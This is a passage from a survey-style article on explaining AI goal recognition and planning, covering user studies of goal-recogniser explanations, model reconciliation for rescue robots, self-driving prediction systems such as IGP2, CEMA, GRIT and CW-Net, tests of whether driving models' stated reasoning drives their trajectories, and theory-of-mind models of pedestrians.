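In one of the mismatches, the method's explanation was the last of eight moves, which brought the player to the side from which it could push two boxes together. The students marked the seventh move and the second, which had led away from the other goals. They gave the second move again in answer to "why not?" The researchers suggest that the students confused the two questions, but the students may have thought the move that ruled out the alternatives was a good reason for the prediction. When the researchers later showed them both explanations, all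 three students preferred the method's. This is evidence that the method's explanations are plausible, but the sample is very small.

In the main study, 60 people recruited online watched six ten-second clips of Sokoban and predicted the player's goal. Everyone saw the recogniser's prediction, and half also saw an explanation. The group with explanations scored higher. If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time (p = 0.05). This group also rated the recogniser as more reliable (p = 0.04) and safer (p = 0.02). The differences in confidence (p = 0.12) and perceived predictability (p = 0.18) were not statistically significant.

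The 2024 paper appears to report the same study, since the satisfaction ratings are identical, but with 65 valid responses and a p-value of 0.03 for the prediction score. Either way, the evidence for better predictions is modest. It is also ambiguous, because an explanation could raise the score by persuading people to accept a correct prediction without helping them understand it. To separate persuasion from understanding, researchers have to include cases where the recogniser is wrong.

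### Detecting illegal fishing

Alshehri and colleagues included such cases in a study with 280 participants. Each participant saw eight maps of a vessel's path. They estimated how likely the vessel was to be heading for each of three ports, and judged whether the Coast Guard should intercept it for suspected illegal activity. One group had no help, and another saw the recogniser's predictions. A third also saw the observations cited as evidence, and a fourth saw those observations together with what the vessel would have done if it had a different goal.

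The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the actual outcome, so lower is better. On the destination task, people who saw only the predictions did worse than people who had no help (p = 0.002). People who saw both evidence and alternative actions did better than the prediction-only group (p < 0.001), but not clearly better than the group without help (p = 0.1). The full explanation may therefore have done little more than undo the harm of showing people the predictions.

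For the Coast Guard decision, accuracy did not differ between the four groups (p = 0.98). The researchers suggest that participants had too much information to combine. The two groups that received explanations also took longer than the other two.

The study also measured how often people were wrong when the recogniser was wrong (over-reliance) and how often they were wrong when it was right (under-reliance). On the destination task, adding only the cited evidence increased over-reliance compared with showing the prediction alone (p = 0.02). The group that also saw the alternative actions had less over-reliance than the evidence-only group (p = 0.03) and less under-reliance than either the evidence-only or the prediction-only group (p < 0.001 for both). Neither measure differed significantly between groups for the Coast Guard decision.

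So the helpful part of the explanation was the part that needs a planner. This gives some support for plan representations, but the study did not compare them with explanations of a neural network. The two groups that received explanations gave similar satisfaction ratings, although one used the recogniser's predictions noticeably better than the other.

### Showing the evidence and withholding the prediction

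One way to keep people from relying too heavily on a prediction is to hide it. In the 2025 study by Alshehri and colleagues, one group of participants saw evidence for and against each possible goal but no prediction. Two other groups saw the earlier method's explanations, one with the recogniser's probabilities and the other with only the predicted goal. The 275 participants made the same kinds of decision about vessels in six scenarios, and the recogniser was right half the time.

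In the destination task, people who saw only evidence were less accurate than the predicted-goal group in three scenarios, two of them designed to be simple, and more accurate in the other three. They were significantly more accurate than the group that saw probabilities in only one of the six scenarios. They relied less on wrong predictions than either other group, but they were also more often wrong when the recogniser was right. Hiding the prediction apparently made people follow the recogniser less in general, without making them better at telling when to follow it.

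On the Coast Guard decision, the evidence group did better than the probability group in two scenarios. It did better than the predicted-goal group in one scenario and worse in two. The evidence group also finished faster than the probability group. However, it found the system less predictable than both other groups did, and it tended to be less satisfied with the explanations than the predicted-goal group.

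da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, kept the prediction and told people what was wrong with it. Their scenarios involve robots collecting rock and soil on another planet, and the user has to work out which of six missions the robots are carrying out. An "impact" explanation names the most likely missions and the observations that raised their probabilities most. A "critique" adds any evidence that conflicts with the prediction.

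To find that evidence, a planner checks whether each action has reduced the number of steps needed to meet a mission requirement. In one scenario, the recogniser ranked missions 2 and 6 highest, at 23.7% and 22.5%. According to the critique, a robot had just driven to waypoint 3, which brought it closer to collecting soil at waypoints 3 and 7. Missions 2 and 6 did not require this soil, whereas every observation so far was useful for missions 1 and 4.

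The critique is a second opinion about the robots, based on a separate model of their actions. It doesn't describe how the recogniser reached its answer, because the method treats the recogniser as a black box. The critique can therefore show that a prediction about the robots is wrong, even when an explanation of the recogniser's computation would be accurate.

The 141 participants rated each mission's likelihood from 1 to 7, first without the recogniser's prediction, then with it, and then with an explanation. One group saw only impact explanations, one saw only critiques, and one saw both in turn. The table shows the average ratings for the correct missions.

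| Recogniser's top two missions | Critique group, prediction only | Critique group, with critique | Both-explanations group, prediction only | Both-explanations group, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 5.09 | 5.56 | 5.43 | 5.80 |
| One correct | 4.60 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 5.26 |
| Both wrong | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.61 | 4.79 |

Critiques raised the ratings of correct missions when at least one of the recogniser's top two guesses was right. They made no significant difference when both were wrong, although that is when they should be most useful. No explanation significantly lowered the ratings of wrong missions, and impact explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. Even so, participants who saw both kinds side by side preferred critiques on five of six measures, including how well they helped people judge when to trust the system.

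da Silva Ferreira and colleagues conclude that researchers should not evaluate explanations by such ratings alone. They also allow that their critiques may have been too mild, or that paid online participants may not have paid enough attention.

### A robot with a newer map

In all these studies, the user and the recogniser had the same map. An accurate explanation can still fail if the user's map is out of date. Suppose a building has partly collapsed, and a commander outside sends a robot to reach a trapped person. The commander's old map shows an open 40-metre east corridor, an open 60-metre south corridor, and a 70-metre north corridor blocked by a wall. Rubble now blocks the east and south corridors, and the wall in the north corridor has fallen. Five other changes to the building do not affect any route to the person.

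The robot takes the north corridor, which looks impossible to the commander. If it explained that it had chosen the shortest route, the commander would have no reason to believe it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that in such cases the robot should correct the person's model. The robot looks for the smallest set of corrections after which its plan π costs no more than the best plan in the corrected model M:

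C(π, M) = C*(M)

C(π, M) is the plan's cost in that model, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. Each correction has to agree with the robot's own model. The table compares this with two simpler policies.

| What the robot reports | Number of facts | How the north route now looks to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Every difference between the maps | 8 | Possible, and the shortest |
| Only the changes along its own route | 1 | Possible, but the east and south corridors look shorter |
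| The smallest sufficient set | 3 | Possible, and the shortest |

A program finds the smallest set of corrections by starting with the person's model and trying corrections one at a time, then in combination. It first tries those that concern the robot's plan or the plan the person would expect. For each corrected model, it runs a planner to check whether any plan is still better than the robot's. The method assumes that the robot has an accurate record of the person's model and that the person can work out the best plan in it, but neither is guaranteed during a rescue.

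A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns another true fact. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, and tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm first. Learning that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan look like the best one. If the person then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks impossible, because they still don't know that tucking in the arm lowers it. The paper therefore defines a stricter kind of explanation that no further correction can overturn. In this example, such an explanation would need two facts, for instance that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking it also lowers the torso.

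The stricter kind also protects against a more serious error. The method assumes that the robot's plan is the best one in its own model, but a greedy planner may have missed a better one. Suppose one of the other changes in the building had opened a 50-metre west corridor that the planner missed. The commander's map shows that corridor as closed, so the same three facts, though true, would still lead the commander to conclude wrongly that the north corridor is shortest. The stricter kind of explanation could not mislead the commander this way, because it must still hold after the west corridor is corrected on the map.

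### People playing robot and commander

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea in a simulated rescue. Twenty-two students played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. When asked to show that the route was possible and the best available, most students marked every difference. When also asked to use as little information as possible, most marked only the smallest set of changes needed to show this. Students agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes.

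In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely possible. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They also lost 5 points for asking for an explanation, which gave them a reason to ask only when unsure. According to the researchers, the large majority of those who asked then answered correctly. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

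The study had no group that judged the same routes without being able to ask for explanations, so it does not show how much the explanations helped. Whenever people received a full or minimal explanation, the route was the best one, so someone who just trusted the robot would have answered correctly in all those cases. The explanations that covered only the robot's own route are a better test, because on several maps they were not enough to prove that the route was the best. The researchers report that people usually judged those cases correctly too, which suggests that they were checking the explanation against the map.

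A robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a route that makes sense on the commander's old map. People asked for explanations of these routes less often, but still about a third of the time. The routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. A compromise that needed only one correction had a cost of 8.5. In an emergency, reporting two or three blocked corridors would usually be better than taking a route with nearly three times the cost.

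### Why this route rather than that one?

Model reconciliation justifies a plan against every alternative, but often the commander has only one in mind and asks, "Why the north corridor rather than the east one?" The system answers by making a second plan that must use the east corridor and comparing it with the first. A designer can encode this requirement with the same kind of marker that Ramírez and Geffner used for observations.

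There may be no plan that meets the requirement. If there is one, it may cost more than the original, or it may cost less, which means the robot's plan was mistaken. For the east corridor, the planner finds no plan because rubble blocks the way, and the robot has to report only that. In the 2018 study, some of the students who played the robot wrote explanations like this without being asked, comparing the cost of their route with that of an alternative.

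The explanation depends on how the requirement is worded. Suppose the building also has an open basement tunnel that gives a route of 85 metres, and the commander asks why the robot doesn't use it. If the requirement is only that the robot must enter the tunnel, the planner may send it two metres in and straight back out, for a total of 74 metres. "That would be four metres longer" is then true of the plan, but the commander was asking about going through the tunnel. If the robot has to leave the tunnel at the far end, the plan is 85 metres long, which is 15 metres longer than the robot's 70-metre route.

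The alternative actions in the goal-recognition studies are a short form of the same method. Each is the first action of the new plan, given without a comparison of plan costs, so it can sound more definite than it should. In the grid example, according to the explanation, the agent would have moved right at the end if it had wanted goal 3. Alshehri and colleagues note that this move also lies on a longer route to goal 2, so it would not have ruled out goal 2. And if several routes to a rejected goal are equally short, the agent might not have made the move that the planner chose.

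### Are beliefs and goals enough?

The commander will probably be satisfied to hear that the robot went north because it wanted to reach the trapped person and believed that the other corridors were blocked. The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that such an explanation can suffice. When people justify their actions to each other, they give their beliefs and goals, and nobody expects an account of their brain activity. Human decisions are often opaque even to the people who make them. Zerilli and his colleagues think it is a double standard to demand more from a machine.

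This is a good argument about how much detail an explanation needs. The Sokoban and StarCraft observers also explained actions by goals and plans, and a list of every state the planner searched would be no use to a commander. But the argument doesn't show that a particular statement about beliefs and goals is true of the system. The recogniser that ranked destinations by straight-line distance could display "she wants to reach the cafeteria by the shortest route" beside every prediction, even though it never compared any routes.

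People also give reasons that did not cause their actions, as a defender could point out, but we don't accept such reasons once we find out. If a manager says she rejected an applicant because he lacked a licence, and we learn that she hired several others without one, we stop believing her explanation. We don't need to examine her brain, because we can see how she treated other applicants to whom the same reason applied.

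The same test works for the robot because its "belief" that the east corridor is blocked is an entry in its map. An engineer can delete the entry and see whether the robot then chooses the east corridor.

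## Predicting other drivers: inverse planning and deep networks in self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to predict what other drivers will do without knowing their goals. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues built IGP2 (*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, 2020), which works out plans for the other drivers and uses them to plan its own driving. Other teams have trained neural networks to drive and either made part of the network readable or trained it to state a reason before each manoeuvre.

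### One lane change, step by step

IGP2 assumes that every other vehicle is heading for one of a limited number of places and gets there by combining manoeuvres from a fixed list: following a lane, changing lanes, turning, giving way and stopping. In one of the paper's scenarios, the self-driving car is in the right-hand lane and is planning to go straight on at a junction. Another car cuts in from the left lane and slows down.

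A hand-written rule lists the other car's possible goals, which are the ends of the roads in view. Here it could go straight on or turn off. For each goal, a search program finds the fastest sequence of manoeuvres from the car's first observed position. It then finds the fastest way to finish the journey from the car's present position, and joins this to the driving observed so far. IGP2 gives both trajectories a reward, a weighted sum that covers driving time, jerkiness, the sharpness of bends and the distance to the vehicle in front. Like Ramírez and Geffner's method, it turns the difference into a likelihood:

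L = exp(reward with the observed driving − reward of the best plan from the start)

In an invented example, a driver cuts in and slows down. This loses her 0.2 points of reward if she is turning off and 2 points if she is going straight. The likelihoods of this behavior are 0.82 and 0.14 respectively, so with equal priors the probability that she is turning off is 86%.

IGP2 then chooses its own manoeuvre by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and gradually favours the choices that have worked best. In each of 30 simulations, it samples a goal and a path for the other car according to their probabilities and tries a series of manoeuvres for the self-driving car. In most of these simulations, the other car brakes for the turn and holds up anyone behind it, so IGP2 chooses to change to the left lane.

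| Step | What IGP2 computes | What this contributes to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| List the goals | Ends of the visible roads | The other car may go straight on or turn off |
| Compare plans | Reward lost under each goal | Cutting in and slowing makes little sense if it is going straight on |
| Predict paths | Up to two likely paths to each goal | It will brake for the turn |
| Search | Estimated value of each manoeuvre | Staying behind it would take longer |

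Each explanation in the last column corresponds to something the program used, but it also depends on the program's assumptions. When IGP2 plans for another driver, it ignores possible collisions and assumes the surrounding traffic keeps a constant speed. A driver who brakes for something the search ignores could therefore look like one who is about to turn.

Another scenario shows how much IGP2's inferences depend on its list of possible goals. A car stops behind a queue, leaving a gap at a junction. Once the car's speed reaches zero, IGP2 adds "stopping here" to the list, and that goal becomes more probable. Albrecht and colleagues interpret this as the driver wanting to let the self-driving car in, but IGP2 would make the same calculation if the car had stalled.

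### Shorter journeys in simulation

Albrecht and colleagues ran each of four scenarios 100 times with varied starting positions and speeds. The table compares IGP2's average driving time with those of two simpler planners. One assumes that other cars keep their current speed and lane, and the other always waits until oncoming traffic with priority has passed.

| Scenario | IGP2 | Constant-speed prediction | Always waits |
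|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing car ahead | 5.97 s | 6.04 s | 6.01 s |
| Turning at a junction | 7.24 s | 9.80 s | 12.89 s |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 s | 10.49 s | 10.90 s |
| Merging into a queue | 10.83 s | 12.83 s | 16.78 s |

Recognising goals made almost no difference to the time taken in the first scenario, because all the planners changed lanes. At the junction it saved several seconds, because IGP2 inferred that a slowing car was waiting to turn across the oncoming traffic and pulled out while that car waited.

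The researchers also made some cars behave unexpectedly, slowing as if to leave the roundabout and then accelerating straight on. A version of IGP2 that considered only each car's most likely goal had collisions in 2–3% of these runs, while the full version had none. An explanation that names only the most likely goal would therefore leave out the less likely goals that made the full version more cautious.

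These results depend on simulated drivers, which used hand-written rules to choose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 plans with. The simulation therefore guaranteed that one of IGP2's two assumptions about other vehicles was true.

### Turning the search into sentences

IGP2 produces numbers and trajectories, which take expertise to interpret. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, automated the interpretation with a program called XAVI. It takes the record of one tree search and builds a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables covering the other cars' goals and paths, the self-driving car's manoeuvres, the rewards and the outcome. When a passenger asks why the car didn't go straight on, XAVI looks up what happened in the simulations where it went straight on, then fills in a sentence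 template. For the lane change, it reports that going straight on would probably have been slower because the other car probably changes right and then exits right.

XAVI's explanations can give the wrong cause. In the junction scenario, the self-driving car's destination is to the right. XAVI's explanation for not going left is that the car would not have reached its goal "because vehicle 1 likely turns left". But a left turn leads away from the destination whatever vehicle 1 does. XAVI selects the cause by comparing another car's path with the self-driving car's manoeuvres, without checking whether that path affected the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that vehicle 1 was not directly responsible.

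They also describe XAVI as post hoc, and say that without a formal proof they cannot claim it is completely faithful to IGP2. XAVI leaves out the individual time steps and how the search updates its estimates.

XAVI's successor, CEMA, handles several interacting vehicles and gives more detailed causes (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*). It explains a manoeuvre by rewinding the scene to a moment before the manoeuvre and simulating 100 alternative futures. The self-driving car changes lanes in some of these futures, and CEMA compares their average rewards with those of the rest to find the purpose of the lane change. The largest difference is in the time taken to reach the goal.

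To find how the other cars affected the decision, CEMA describes each future by yes-or-no features, such as whether the other car slows down or stops. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight, to predict whether the lane change occurs. It treats the features with the largest weights as the causes. In the lane-change scenario, CEMA's explanation is that changing lanes will save time and that the other car will be slower because it will decelerate and turn right.

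CEMA's alternatives are complete simulated drives, which avoids the damaged inputs that undermine many feature attributions. But its regression weights still measure association. A car that turns right usually also slows down, so the regression splits the weight between those two features. The simulated drives also depend on IGP2's predictions about drivers, so any error in those predictions carries over into the causes CEMA identifies.

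CEMA still found the main causes of the lane change with 20 vehicles and 180 features. The researchers judged correctness by comparing its answers with the explanations written for IGP2, and some of the same people worked on both systems. CEMA needs only a program that can simulate how the traffic might continue, so the self-driving car doesn't need a plan representation for this kind of explanation. According to the paper, the simulation could use trained networks.

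In the user study, 54 people explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated the best of these explanations and CEMA's on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 points higher than the human ones, which was not statistically significant. When the screen did not label which explanations were CEMA's, the gap was 0.22 points and significant (p < 0.05).

People who answered a trust questionnaire after reading the explanations scored 0.11 points higher than those who answered it beforehand (p < 0.05). But they had read both kinds of explanation, so this small increase can't be attributed to CEMA alone. Neither the ratings nor the questionnaire tested whether people could predict what the car would do next.

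### Real traffic and a recogniser that doesn't plan

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) keeps the goals but replaces the planner with decision trees trained on recorded traffic. Each tree applies up to seven tests for one goal, such as whether the car is in the correct lane or how fast it is going. The likelihood starts at 0.5, and the result of each test multiplies it by a learned weight. In one example, being in the correct lane to go straight on multiplies it by 1.97, and pointing more than 0.05 radians to the left multiplies it by 0.30, leaving about 0.29. Given the features, a person can work through these calculations by hand, so GRIT's trees are simulatable in Lipton's sense, unlike IGP2's search.

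The researchers compared GRIT with IGP2's goal recogniser and two neural networks on traffic recorded at three junctions and a roundabout. One network was an LSTM, and the other, GR-ESP, generated possible future paths and counted how many ended near each goal.

| Recogniser | Accuracy | Speed | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Highest overall | Fastest | Not possible, according to the researchers |
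| GRIT | Similar to the LSTM at two sites, slightly lower at two | Second | Yes |
| GR-ESP | Lowest until almost the end of the path | Third | Not possible, according to the researchers |
| IGP2 | Lower than the LSTM and GRIT | Too slow for real time | Infeasible |

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every possible input, not just the test cases. A program translates the trees into logical statements and either proves the property or returns a counterexample, taking an average of 65 milliseconds per tree. For 43 of the 47 trees, it proved that intervening to put a vehicle in the correct lane for a goal, with everything else unchanged, never makes that goal less likely.

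The researchers expected "straight on" to always be the most probable goal for a car in the lane for going straight on, but the program found a counterexample. GRIT gave "straight on" a probability of only 20% because the car was stationary, far from the junction and pointing slightly left. The researchers considered this answer sensible. They also proved that the probability never falls to 20% or below for a car in that lane.

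GRIT's explanations describe patterns in past traffic, though. A tree can show that cars pointing left at this junction tended to turn left, but it cannot produce the route a driver would take if the road were closed. The researchers trained separate trees for each site and left new locations to future work.

IGP2 was less accurate partly because it sometimes found no plan to the goal the driver actually reached. It gave the true goal a probability of zero in these cases, which made up 1% of samples at the roundabout and between 1 and 10% at the junctions. An explanation that the other car could not reach that goal would accurately describe IGP2's search but would be false, since the driver did reach it.

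The settings for this comparison could also make explanations of IGP2's predictions misleading in a subtler way. For the three junctions, the researchers set the weight of driving time in IGP2's reward to zero and the weight of the car's heading to 1,000. The search still looked for the fastest plans, but time played no direct part in comparing their rewards. An explanation like those in the original paper, such as "The car's driving suggests it will turn off, because there was a quicker way to go straight on", would therefore misdescribe how IGP2 ranked the goals at these junctions.

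Errors in perception are harder to spot because they occur before the plan is inferred. In the original tests, the simulator supplied the vehicles' positions and speeds, and a simulated detector gave 90% probability to each car's true manoeuvre. On a real road, a sensor might place a car half a metre too far to the right. IGP2 could then explain why the driver changed lanes when she had stayed in her lane. GRIT has the same weakness, since its questions use the same kind of measurements.

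### Concepts inside a deep planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, started with a neural network that had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. The network generates possible trajectories, and its last layer scores each one by how human it looks. The researchers replaced that layer with two new ones. The first turns the network's internal vector into probabilities for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The second computes the score from these concepts alone. They trained the new layers to recognise labelled situations and to make the same choices as the original planner. In simulation, the resulting planner, CW-Net, performed within 1% of the original on every measure.

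Because the score has no other input, the concepts certainly contribute to the decision, but their names may be misleading. On data not used to train the network, the concepts' average precision was 23%, meaning that fewer than a quarter of CW-Net's detections matched the label. The dashboard also showed concept probabilities only for the chosen trajectory. CW-Net calculates them for every candidate trajectory, and its choice depends on how they differ between candidates.

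The researchers tested CW-Net in a real car, on private ground with a safety driver. The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area, and the driver assumed the area was the cause. The display instead gave "close to another vehicle" as the explanation. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the probability assigned to that explanation fell and the car set off.

At another spot, the car stopped beside a traffic cone while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with a similar reading. The driver had been wrong to blame the cone, while CW-Net's explanation was at least consistent with what happened. If it was right, the planner was reacting as though there were a stopped vehicle ahead.

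In the last case, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the displayed probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began approaching more slowly. The researchers later found that the planner had not accounted for the cyclist and had chosen paths that would have hit him. A separate set of safety rules had stopped the car. The driver learned something important from the display only because it described the planner and not the whole car.

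These road tests changed the scene and compared the car's behaviour with the explanation. They are good evidence against the driver's guesses about the pick-up area and the cone, but weaker evidence that the named concepts caused the stops, because moving away from parked cars changes many of the network's inputs at once. A more direct test would set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero inside the network, leave the other concepts alone, and see whether the car still stopped.

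In an online study, 120 people read about the same three situations and rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first impressions. The average rating was 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who saw generic ones. The explanations therefore corrected specific errors, which is more useful than making people trust the car. But the researchers had chosen situations in which the driver's first impression was wrong, so the study provides little evidence of how often the explanations would help on ordinary journeys.

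### Changing the stated reason

More recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and produce both text and a trajectory. The text might be "A pedestrian is entering the crossing, so the car will slow down." *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that a trajectory produced after reasoning does not necessarily result from it. One test is to change the reasoning and see whether the trajectory changes.

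Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, did this with models they had trained on about 50,000 driving examples. They replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue from there. The table gives driving scores over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the planned path with a recording of a human driver, while the closed-loop score comes from a simulated car following the plan.

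| Model | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| With images, reasoning and vehicle data | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same model with a contradictory decision inserted | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| Trained without images or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Trained without vehicle data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A model that received only the vehicle data (the car's current state, recent movements and navigation goal) drove as well as one that also had images and reasoning. The researchers then mirrored the car's recent sideways movements, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction too, but in every output they inspected from their main model, the text still gave reasons for the original direction.

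The high scores without images partly reflect how predictable three seconds of driving are, and the researchers were testing their own models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models from other teams: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They changed the meaning of each model's reasoning, for example from passing a stopped truck on the left to passing on the right, and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, since a model might react to any change of wording.

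The edits had small effects compared with blanking out the cameras, but blanking the cameras removes the whole scene, so the text may still have some influence. In a second experiment, the researchers edited the images to remove the object a model had named as its reason, then let three of the models reason and plan again. They conclude from both experiments that the stated reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

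Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report a similar result for Alpamayo-1.5. Its trajectory did not change when they inserted reasons for incompatible manoeuvres, but they tried this on only one scene. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between how accurately a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it predicted the car's path.

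If someone inserts the false reason "the road is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore it and brake for safety. But this also means that the cameras or the vehicle data can determine the manoeuvre regardless of the text. The text might still predict what the car will do in ordinary traffic, because the text and the manoeuvre come from the same inputs. A passenger could then use it as a forecast, but an investigator could not rely on it to find out why the car had braked.

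In IGP2, the inferred goal affects the choice of manoeuvre. If an engineer sets the probability that the other car is turning off to zero, the search no longer simulates any future in which that car brakes for the turn. Staying in the right-hand lane then looks better, so the self-driving car may not change lanes. The engineer can test this without knowing whether the other driver meant to turn.

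## Adding beliefs and desires: a simulated pedestrian study

A visitor may walk up to a locked door because she wants something behind it and doesn't know that it is locked. To explain her walk that way, a recogniser has to represent her beliefs as well as her desires. Psychologists call the human ability to do this *theory of mind*. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built it into inverse planning, and later systems learn some or all of it from data. For example, Doering and colleagues trained a network on simulated pedestrians, with separate outputs for beliefs and desires. They could check both outputs against the true values, which their simulator had set.

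### Inferring beliefs and desires together

In an example from Baker and colleagues, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. From the start, the student can see the Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that he wanted Mexican food, although the Mexican truck never appears.

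The model represents the student's belief as a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks. When a parking spot comes into his line of sight, Bayes' rule updates those probabilities. His desires are the rewards he would get from eating at each truck, and every action costs him 1. For each combination of starting belief and rewards, a planner estimates the value Q of each action he could take next. The model then assumes that he chooses actions with these probabilities:

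P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q)

The constant β has the same role as b in Ramírez and Geffner's formula. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each combination, based on all the actions the observer has seen.

Sixteen people watched such scenes and rated what the student wanted and what he had expected to find. The full model matched their ratings substantially better than two simpler versions, one in which the student always knows where every truck is and one in which he never updates his beliefs. In five of the 78 scenes, which the researchers analysed separately, the student took the longer way round to look behind the building. No combination of beliefs and desires in the model made this route rational. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to also infer what an agent had seen.

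A belief or a desire can explain the same action. Suppose the office building also has a snack bar, and the visitor walks there although the cafeteria is closer. She may like the snack bar better, or she may think the cafeteria is closed. In this invented example, 70% of visitors prefer the cafeteria. Normally 10% of them believe it is closed, but 60% do on a day when the lobby has a sign about it.

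| She prefers | She believes the cafeteria is | Chance of this walk | Probability after the walk, no sign | Probability after the walk, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria | Open | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.020 |
| Cafeteria | Closed | 0.95 | 0.180 | 0.577 |
| Snack bar | Open | 0.90 | 0.658 | 0.156 |
| Snack bar | Closed | 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.247 |

The probability that she prefers the snack bar is 0.735 without the sign and 0.403 with it, although she walked the same route in both cases. An observer who disagrees with the conclusion can see which assumption to dispute.

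### ToMnet's unlabelled vectors

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead used a neural network called ToMnet. One part turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors together. A second part turns the agent's current episode so far into another vector, which the researchers call a mental-state embedding. A third part uses both vectors and the current scene to predict the agent's next action and which objects it will pick up. Training adjusts all three parts together to improve the predictions, without labelling any number in either vector.

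After training on many agents in small grid worlds, ToMnet could predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from a few episodes. Without any training labels for beliefs, it also learned to predict the behaviour of agents that had false beliefs about where objects were. In the inverse-planning model, a researcher had to write down the possible beliefs, the rewards and the planning rule in advance.

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that people understand each other without knowing what happens in each other's brains, and that such understanding should be measured by how well it supports prediction and planning. That is a fair standard for a predictor, but an engineer cannot use ToMnet to find out what an agent would do if it believed the cafeteria was closed, because no number in the vector stands for that belief. In a later experiment, the researchers also trained ToMnet to output agents' beliefs,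 but this output can be accurate without being used to predict the agents' actions.

### Walkers with false beliefs

In Doering and colleagues' network, the prediction depends on the labelled outputs. Their simulated map has 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each walker has fixed preferences among the categories and among the destinations in each category. It also has a list of 24 yes-or-no entries showing whether it believes each destination is open. All the destinations are open, so a walker's only possible false beliefs are that some are closed.

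For each walk, the simulator draws a category according to the walker's preferences, removes the places in that category that the walker believes are closed, and draws a destination from the rest. Suppose a walker chooses among four food places with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it believes the first is closed, the probabilities of the other three become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The simulator then generates a nearly shortest route. The training data were 2,040 walks by 15 walkers. Each walker believed either that every place was open or that three to five places were closed.

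The network receives ten of the walker's other walks, five recent ones, and the current path so far. It predicts the walker's preferences from the ten walks, and the walker's beliefs from those and the five recent ones. If a walker used to visit a place often and has recently stayed away, it may believe the place is closed. The last part of the network predicts the destination from 24 predicted preferences, 24 predicted beliefs, and a vector of 64 numbers that summarises the current path.

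Anything the network uses from the earlier walks therefore has to pass through 48 labelled numbers, which the researchers call a bottleneck. The network encodes the current path separately, in 64 unlabelled numbers, so beliefs and desires only partly explain its decisions.

The bottleneck network also had an advantage over ordinary predictors because it trained on the walkers' true beliefs and preferences. To separate the effect of these labels from that of the bottleneck, the researchers trained a matched control. It has the same inputs and learns to predict beliefs and preferences from the same labels, but its last part predicts the destination directly from the vectors that summarise the earlier walks. Changing the control's predicted beliefs would therefore not change its predicted destination, so a display that explained the prediction by those beliefs would be post hoc.

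### What the bottleneck does to accuracy

The main test used combinations of false beliefs that did not appear in training. The table gives the percentage of walks in which each method ranked the true destination first.

| Share of path shown | Matched control | Bottleneck network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.3 | 19.4 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 28.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 |
| 75% | 40.3 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
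| 100% | 43.6 | 51.9 | 94.4 |

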